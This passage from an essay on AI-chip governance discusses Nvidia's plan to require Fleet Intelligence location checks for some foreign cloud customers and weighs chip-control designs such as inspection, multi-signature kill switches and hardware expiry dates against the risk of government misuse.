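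Nvidia then adopted a form of tracking itself. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), it said on November 30, 2026, that it would require some of its customers, specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. These companies will have to prove where their chips are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Less than 16 months earlier, in its 2025 post, Nvidia had contrasted kill switches with optional software that customers control.

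None of these reports says that Fleet Intelligence can turn off a chip, and catching smugglers is a legitimate purpose. But the change still supports the objection to built-in controls, because it shows how quickly a voluntary tool can become compulsory. Adding the ability to disable chips would not need much new technology. Ansari describes "region locking," which would disable any chip that could not confirm its location.

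### Designs that answer the objection

Physical inspection resists misuse best, because a later government would inherit a staff of inspectors but no way to switch off chips. Location checks and guarantee processors come close if their hardware cannot disable a chip and the chip's owner can refuse updates. A hostile government could still use the information these methods collect to decide whose data center to raid, but it would have to send police. Other people would see the raid, and the owner could challenge it in court.

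Buterin's proposal to have each signature cover all devices addresses the fear of selective punishment, but it makes the worst possible abuse more severe because withholding a signature could shut down every device. Requiring two of three signatures, instead of all three, would make it much harder for one captured body to stop the world's AI chips. Neither rule would prevent abuse if one government controlled most of the signers, so at least two of the three would have to be outside any one government's control.

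Offline licenses that one government issues for individual chips do not answer the objection, however well the government that introduces them behaves. Courts and expiry dates would restrain the officials who use the licenses, but a later legislature could repeal those protections and keep the power to disable chips.

Engineers could reduce that danger by putting the expiry date into the hardware. A chip could require signatures for, say, five years and then run freely unless a new group of independent signers extended the system. A government could still order manufacturers to build a simpler switch into the next generation of chips, but those chips would take years to replace the old ones, giving voters, courts and foreign buyers time to object.
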